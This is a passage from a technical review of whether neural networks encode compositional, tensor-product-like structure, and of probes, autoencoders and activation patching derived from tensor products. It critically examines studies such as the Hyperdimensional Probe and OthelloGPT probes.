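A network that builds its codes from shared parts should handle familiar words in new positions, but many networks cannot. In COGS, a test that Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen introduced in 2020, networks translate English sentences into representations of their meaning. A network trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often makes mistakes when the word is an object. *CompoST* (2025) lists similar failures by recurrent networks on SCAN, by transformers on new combinations of familiar question parts, and by BERT.

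The experiments with withheld pairs do not contradict these findings, because McCoy and colleagues withheld the pairs only from the tensor product encoder and did not restrict the target networks' training. The results therefore show that a network's codes for pairs in its training data fit a common pattern, but not that the network would extend the pattern to a pair absent from that data.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may develop compositional codes only for combinations that occur in training. They illustrate this with word2vec, a system from 2013 that learns one vector for each word. Its vectors seemed to follow regular patterns, such as king − man + woman ≈ queen. But word2vec is a lookup table that adjusts each word's vector separately, so if "queen" had never occurred in training, nothing would have adjusted its vector to fit the pattern. Later researchers questioned how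 well such equations hold, but the example requires only that they could hold.

This explanation is less convincing for a transformer, which would compute its vector for "hedgehog as object" from the same word vector and matrices it uses for "hedgehog as subject", rather than look up a separate one. The result may still be wrong, because the nonlinear layers have never received this combination. One could test this by withholding a pair from the target network as well and checking whether its vector for that pair matches the one predicted from familiar pairs.

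If the vectors did match, the mistakes would have to come from the layers that use them. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) found this kind of failure in networks that learned to draw a spot at given coordinates. Their input was already compositional, with separate codes for the horizontal and vertical coordinates, but they failed on combinations from a region left out of training and often drew several spots instead of one. The deeper layers seemed to mix the coordinates again or rely on memorised local features.

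*A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) proves a compatible result. Under certain assumptions, a network generalises to new combinations if and only if its structure matches that of the task and each of its components keeps all the information it needs and nothing more. Because this condition applies to every component, a hidden layer with compositional codes is not enough to meet it.

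Still, the quality of the codes seems to matter. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) measured the difference between a transformer's code for an expression and a code derived from those of its parts. In an artificial language similar to SCAN, models with smaller differences did better on new combinations. But *Disassociating performance from compositional feature learning* (2025) argues that some architectures generalise on particular tasks without any compositional strategy, so success on new combinations does not prove that a model's codes are compositional.

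It is unclear how far the older failures apply to current language models. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) considers recent networks successful enough to remove a major obstacle to treating them as models of human cognition, but *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) cites a study in which even state-of-the-art language models failed at compositional generalisation. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) makes a positive claim about harnesses, the software that manages a model's prompts and tools, rather than about the model alone. Researchers using SCAN and COGS can guarantee that a combination is new because they control all of the training data, but this is usually impossible with a model trained on much of the internet.

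### Eliminated, implemented or approximated

The evidence for shared parts reopens the dispute that began with Fodor and Pylyshyn. If networks without built-in symbols do well at language and mathematics, an eliminativist can argue that theories of mind do not need symbols either. *Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language* (2021) classes deep networks as eliminative and non-compositional. It notes that in a Classical system the symbols "Tuesday" and "Thursday" have no inherent similarity. A tensor product can use similar vectors for the two words and still bind each one to its role, so similarity between word vectors does not separate networks from compositional systems.

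An implementationalist would conclude from the same successes that the networks have built a symbol system internally. McCoy and colleagues reject both positions in favour of limitivism, Smolensky's view that networks approach symbol systems without quite becoming them. They think the fitted tensor products are evidence against eliminating symbols. The average success rate of 90.3% means that the pairs influence GPT-OSS's answers, but they think a true symbol system would have responded correctly every time, so they also reject exact implementation.

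This inference from the failed edits is weak, because the edits themselves may have been inaccurate. The researchers estimated every vector they added or subtracted using an encoder with short role vectors and the same roles for every layer. The fitting method can matter a lot. In the experiments with withheld pairs, accuracy for Llama-3.1 rose from 0% to 90% when the researchers added a penalty to the encoder's training, although the language model had not changed. GPT-OSS also makes mistakes without any edits, especially on syllogisms. Unless the researchers excluded problems that it would get wrong anyway, even perfect edits would have fallen short of 100%.

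A suitable control would be a network of similar size that uses exact tensor products. If the same fitting method and edits succeeded almost every time on that network, the failures in GPT-OSS would probably come from the model's own codes. McCoy and colleagues ran a partly similar experiment with known codes, but it involved copying letters and tested withheld pairs, not edits.

They also cite the finding that a decoder reconstructed sentences better from fitted tensor products than from a model's real vectors. Other information in the real vectors could explain this difference, though a bad fit cannot.

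Measurements of the fit leave the same ambiguity. For small recurrent networks, *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* reports that tensor products explained an average of about 94% of the variation in the vectors, while substitution accuracy was 99.97%. The remaining 6% therefore had almost no effect on the output. An implementationalist could compare it to the varying voltages in a computer, which do not stop it from running a program exactly. For full stops in three large language models, tensor products explained more than 60% of the variation, so the remainder may be much larger, but its size alone does not show whether it is noise, other information or a distortion of the symbols.

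Connectionism can also accommodate approximate symbols. The essay *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* argues that people learn with effort to use external symbols, such as written equations, and that both people and networks can internalise approximations of them. Adults who learn a new rule may follow it systematically only 70-90% of the time. The essay argues that internalising symbols in this way does not vindicate symbolic theories, because the intuitions that guide a proof are not themselves a symbol system. It cites the International Mathematical Olympiad, where an AI system that worked in a formal language reached silver-medal standard in 2024 and one that reasoned in ordinary language reached gold a year later.

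McCoy and colleagues accept part of this view. They do not think the symbolic structure in their networks was innate, and they allow that it may have emerged only because symbol users produced the training data. They also suggest that departures from exact symbols may help a network combine strict rules with the statistical judgments that ordinary language requires. The remaining disagreement is about how much of a network's behaviour the symbolic description explains, which may differ between adding numbers and finding a proof.

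To support limitivism over its rivals, researchers would need to show that the departures from tensor products cause predictable mistakes and shrink as a network approaches some limit. McCoy and colleagues leave open which limit this is; their candidates include more training, larger networks, greater numerical precision and less noise. Until the limit is specified, researchers can't use the theory to make a definite prediction about which models should be closest to a symbol system. They could test the effects of training and size by repeating the edits on one model at successive stages of training and on models of several sizes.

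## Probes and other interpretability methods derived from tensor products, 2025-2026

A tensor product encoder predicts a network's vector from roles and fillers, whereas a probe infers what the vector represents. In 2025 and 2026, researchers began using tensor products and vector symbolic architectures (VSAs) to build probes and other tools for examining language models. These tools have to be trained or fitted, so the roles, fillers and binding in their output may come from the tool rather than the network.

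### The Hyperdimensional Probe

Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperdimensional Probe*, trained an additional network to translate a language model's hidden states into VSA codes. Their inputs were analogies such as "Denmark : krone = Mexico : peso". They gave each of 2,996 words a random vector of 4,096 entries, all 1 or −1, and encoded each analogy with Gayler's multiply-add-permute scheme:

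sign(Denmark × krone + Mexico × peso)

Multiplying this code by the vector for "Mexico" then gives a noisy version of the vector for "peso".

To obtain hidden states, the researchers gave a language model each analogy without its last word. They took the final token's vectors from the second half of the layers, grouped them into five clusters and added up the cluster averages. They then trained an encoder to turn this sum into the VSA code of the complete analogy. Each of the six language models, from GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters) to Llama 4 Scout (109 billion), had its own encoder, with 55 to 71 million weights.

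On test analogies, the encoders got about 93% of the entries right. But adding two random pairs makes half of the entries zero, and if zeros count as −1, three-quarters of the entries in every code are −1. An encoder that always answered −1 would therefore get 75% right, the same score that Bronzini and colleagues report for shuffled hidden states.

The main experiment used the same word pairs in a new template, as in "Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to". The missing word was the probe's best match 83% of the time on average, ranging from 69% for GPT-2 to 89% for Llama 3.1. The models themselves predicted the word only 35% of the time. Llama 4 Scout did so only 8% of the time, mostly because it predicted a space instead. In the two models whose results the researchers broke down by topic, the probe found no concept for about 90% of analogies between numbers, such as "80 is to 160 as 98 is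 to".

Bronzini and colleagues conclude that VSA codes can faithfully capture what the models represent. However, the product of two random vectors resembles neither of them, so the encoder can learn a separate arbitrary pattern for each pair, such as "Mexico × peso", even if the language model never combines a vector for "Mexico" with one for "peso". The encoder may also have learned from its training examples that Mexico's currency is the peso. It would then only have to recognise from the hidden state that the text is about Mexico and currencies, which might explain part of the gap between 83% and 35%.

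Two control experiments show that the probe uses the hidden state, but not that the hidden state contains the answer. The probe found the missing word 8% of the time with shuffled hidden states and 10% of the time when the researchers unbound the code with unrelated words. A better control would be to train a second encoder with the wrong partners, such as "Mexico × krone". If that encoder returned "krone" just as reliably, the pairing would have come from the encoder.

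The probe also translates in only one direction, so it cannot be used to edit a hidden state and observe the effect. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers used a two-way version to change the language a model wrote in, but they tested only single concepts, not bound pairs. Their second main experiment, on questions about Wikipedia articles, also used no binding and represented each question as a sum of word vectors.

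### Roles and fillers on an Othello board

*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) studies OthelloGPT, a model whose hidden states researchers already understood fairly well. OthelloGPT is an eight-layer transformer trained on 20 million game transcripts to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, without any information about the board. Earlier studies had found that linear probes could recover the whole board state from its hidden states. Each of the 64 squares is empty, occupied by the player whose turn it is, or occupied by the opponent, so the probes have 192 directions in the model's 512-dimensional hidden states. Nothing in the method connects the direction for "D3 is empty" with the one for "D4 is empty".

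The tensor product probe treats the squares as roles and their three possible states as fillers. It multiplies the hidden state h by learned weights M to get a small matrix B, then gives each state c of each square s the score

r_s · (B f_c)

where r_s is the square's vector and f_c is the state's vector. With 52 entries for each square and two for each state, this probe was 99% accurate, as were the linear probes. It needed about 57,000 weights, while they had 98,000.

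These figures overstate the saving. Only the differences between a square's three scores affect the prediction, so linear probes need just two directions per square, or about 66,000 weights in total. A tensor product probe with a 64-entry vector for each square needs slightly more, about 70,000. Lee and colleagues point out that this probe can reproduce any set of linear probes and so imposes no structure. Shortening the square vectors from 64 entries to 52 forces the squares to share directions.

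Lee and colleagues also compressed the linear probes with singular value decomposition, which keeps only the directions that account for most of the differences among the probes. The compressed probes were 85% accurate with as many weights as the tensor product probe, and they needed about 50% more weights to reach 99%. The comparison somewhat favours the tensor product probe, which learned to classify squares within its size limit, whereas the linear probes were compressed after training.

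One of their controls shows that a probe's accuracy alone is not evidence for shared parts. They gave each of the 192 combinations of square and state its own random vector and represented a board as the sum of 64 of these vectors, one per square. The combinations share no parts in this atomic pair coding, yet a tensor product probe trained on it also reached 99% accuracy.

The vectors that the probe learned for the squares are better evidence. For OthelloGPT, about 60% of the vectors closest to a square's own belonged to adjacent squares on the board. The number of rows and columns between two squares explained 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were, compared with 24% for the random codes and 3% for a probe trained on randomly filled boards. The 24% must come from the game itself, since neighbouring squares often change together. The rest suggests that OthelloGPT uses similar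 codes for nearby squares, much as Smolensky had used overlapping role vectors for neighbouring moments in speech. But this similarity is between roles, so the codes for "D3 is empty" and "D4 is empty" could resemble each other without sharing a vector for "empty".

The researchers also changed the state of a square by replacing one product in B with another and converting the difference into an edit of the hidden state. OthelloGPT then predicted the legal moves for the altered board almost without error, even after several changes. This confirms that the model uses its board representation, but edits with the ordinary linear probes worked about as well, so the result is no reason to prefer the tensor product. Lee and colleagues claim only that OthelloGPT's linear directions can be factored as tensor products, and they explicitly do not claim that the model uses tensor products.

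### The linear representation hypothesis

The search for such directions rests on the linear representation hypothesis. In the form given by *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, a hidden state h represents a set of concepts, each with its own vector, and is the sum of these vectors:

h = Σ cᵢ

If the concepts are the words of a sentence, this is a bag of words and loses their order. The tensor product hypothesis replaces the single concepts with pairs of fillers and roles. Allowing for a change of coordinates, it becomes

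h = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

McCoy and colleagues note that the linear representation hypothesis can also handle word order if "cats as subject" and "cats as object" are treated as separate concepts, which is atomic pair coding. Both hypotheses would then describe the hidden state as a sum of vectors, one for each pair. They would differ only in whether the vectors for different pairs are built from the same parts.

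Zhang Enyan and McCoy argue that the tensor product hypothesis can explain why four common interpretability methods work. They fitted tensor product encoders to several networks and derived each method from the fitted encoders. Besides the recurrent networks that copied or reversed six symbols, they used 29,645 sentences of the form "the linguist will see the student", with 77 occupations for both the subject and the object and five verbs.

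The encoders explained 90% to 94% of the variation (R²) in the vectors from three embedding models, which produce one vector for a whole text. They explained 64% to 74% of the variation in the vectors from three language models, taken at the full stop. Zhang Enyan and McCoy suggest that the result was lower for the language models because they had not been trained to summarise a sentence at its full stop.

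### Analogies and probes from one encoder

An additive analogy is a regular difference between vectors, as in king − man + woman ≈ queen. To derive one from a tensor product, take the earlier vectors for "cats" [1, 2], "dogs" [3, −1], subject [1, 0] and object [1, 1]. "Dogs chase dogs" has the rows [6, 3] and [−2, −1], and "cats chase dogs" has the rows [4, 3] and [1, −1]. Subtracting the second matrix from the first leaves [2, 0] and [−3, 0]. Subtracting "cats chase cats" from "dogs chase cats" leaves the same two rows, because the object cancels out. In a fitted encoder, the constant b cancels as well, and the difference is always

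W((f_dogs − f_cats) ⊗ r_subject)

One can therefore use the encoder to calculate the difference between two sentences' vectors without running the network on either sentence. Zhang Enyan and McCoy added these calculated differences to real vectors and looked for the closest match among the candidate sentences or sequences. They found the right one at least as often as when they added differences between real vectors. In ModernBERT, an embedding model, the real differences for the same change of subject had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 to one another and 0.94 to the calculated difference. The real differences may be closer to the calculated one than to one another because fitting the encoder averages out the peculiarities of individual sentences.

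A linear probe for the subject follows from the same encoder in three steps:

1. Subtract b from the hidden state and multiply by an approximate inverse of W, which recovers the tensor product.
2. Multiply the result by the unbinding vector for the subject, which leaves the filler.
3. Take the dot product of this filler with every word vector and choose the word with the highest score.

In the example, W and b change nothing, so the first step is unnecessary. Multiplying the matrix for "cats chase dogs" by the unbinding vector [1, −1] gives [1, 2], which has a dot product of 5 with "cats" and 1 with "dogs". For "dogs chase cats", the result is [3, −1], and the dot products are 1 and 10. Since every step is linear, a single weight matrix can perform all three, as in an ordinary probe. Changing only the unbinding vector gives a probe for the object.

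The first step is not guaranteed to work, because for most of the recurrent networks W reduces a product of 4,096 numbers to 256, and no inverse can recover every possible product from those. Zhang Enyan and McCoy used a regularised inverse, which limits the influence of directions that W nearly erases. They have no firm explanation for why this works, but suggest that the products that actually occur fill only part of the larger space. This is plausible, since 20 symbols in six positions yield at most 120 independent products.

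The constructed probes were usually close to probes trained in the normal way, though not always. These are some of the accuracies:

| Network | Item to identify | Trained probe | Constructed probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmbeddingGemma | Subject | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| ModernBERT | Subject | 99.3% | 89.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, full stop | Object | 99.9% | 98.3% |
| LSTM that copies | Fifth symbol | 85.1% | 71.7% |
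| GRU that reverses | First symbol | 58.7% | 57.3% |

For the GRU, whose code linear probes cannot fully read, the constructed probe does badly at the same position as the trained one.

### Autoencoders and patching

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild hidden states from a few active features out of a large set. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to a recognisable concept. Zhang Enyan and McCoy constructed an autoencoder with one feature for every role-filler pair, such as "linguist as subject". This feature's weights are the ones a constructed subject probe uses to score "linguist", and a second matrix converts the features back into a hidden state.

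Across the six embedding and language models, the constructed autoencoders had an average R² of 0.96, compared with 0.98 for trained ones. These scores can overstate how much of the variation the word-role pairs explain, because an autoencoder receives the real hidden state and can give each feature any positive strength, which lets it pass on information that a list of pairs leaves out. For the language model OLMo-2, the tensor product encoder, which receives only the three words and their roles, had an R² of 0.64, but the autoencoder constructed from it had 0.98. Better evidence that the autoencoder's features represent the pairs is that they were nearly always more active when their pair was present than when it was absent.

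Activation patching copies a hidden state from one prompt into the model's run on another to test where the model stores a piece of information. In one pair of prompts, the first began "the linguist will see the student" and the second "the actor will see the student". Both continued with "the student will be seen by the", so the correct next word was "linguist" for the first and "actor" for the second. Copying the right hidden state from the first prompt into the run on the second makes the model answer "linguist" instead of "actor".

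Instead of copying the state, Zhang Enyan and McCoy calculated it by using the formula for analogies to exchange the two subjects. They did this at every layer and token of three language models and measured how far each change moved the answer. The results correlated with those of ordinary patching at 0.9998 or higher. Most combinations of layer and token probably have little effect under either method, which makes such high correlations easier to reach. But the average difference between the two sets of scores was also at most 0.0014, on a scale where 1 normally means complete restoration of the original answer.

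### The same results from atomic pairs

These derivations show that tensor products are sufficient to explain the four methods, but most of the results would also follow from atomic pair coding. The analogies and the patching differences only replace one pair's vector with another's, as constituent surgery does, so atomic pair coding would give the same results. The autoencoder already has a separate feature for each pair.

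The subject and object probes use the same word vectors, but this does not establish that the network has shared parts. Zhang Enyan and McCoy suggest that the probes may rely on a common representation of the words in the network. However, the sentence encoders, with 128 or 256 entries for each of 82 words and four for each of three roles, were large enough to fit atomic pair coding. Inverting W would then recover the tensor product, including shared word vectors, even if the network had none. Lee and colleagues' control with random codes shows the same problem for a probe trained directly on the hidden states.

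The claim that tensor products offer more than a list of linear directions therefore has to be tested on symbol-position pairs withheld from the encoder. Zhang Enyan and McCoy withheld one symbol at each of the six positions and tested the encoders on sequences containing at least one withheld pair. Substitution accuracy was 100% for both simple recurrent networks, 96% and 95% for the LSTMs, and 82% and 91% for the GRUs. On familiar pairs, it was at least 99.9% for all six networks.

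If the sequences were otherwise random, about 88% of them contained only one missing pair. The chance level is then 100% by McCoy and colleagues' calculation, so R² is more informative here. An encoder with no information about one of six pairs should lose about a sixth of the explained variation on average, which would lower R² by 0.17. The actual losses were between 0.003 and 0.06, so the encoders must have predicted much of the missing code from other pairs.

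For sentences, Zhang Enyan and McCoy withheld seven occupations as subjects and seven others as objects. Average R² was 0.95 on sentences with the withheld noun-role pairs and 0.97 on the rest. This shows that a noun's codes in the two roles have a lot in common, but the common part could just be the noun's identity. If an embedding mostly encodes which words are present and contains little information about roles, an encoder could get the roles of the withheld nouns wrong and still have a high R². Comparing the encoder with a bag-of-words encoder, or using its output to identify the subject, would show whether this happened.

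The fixed template further limits the conclusions. The subject is always the second word and the object always the last, so the encoder cannot separate grammatical roles from positions in the sentence. It is also unclear how much of the variation three pairs would explain in ordinary text, where sentences differ in much more than three words. Zhang Enyan and McCoy chose the template so that they would know which concepts to expect and could study only how the models combine them.

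They did not test withheld pairs on language models. The main evidence that bindings in language models have shared parts is still McCoy and colleagues' experiment, in which a decoder had to recover several withheld nouns from the vector of a single full stop.
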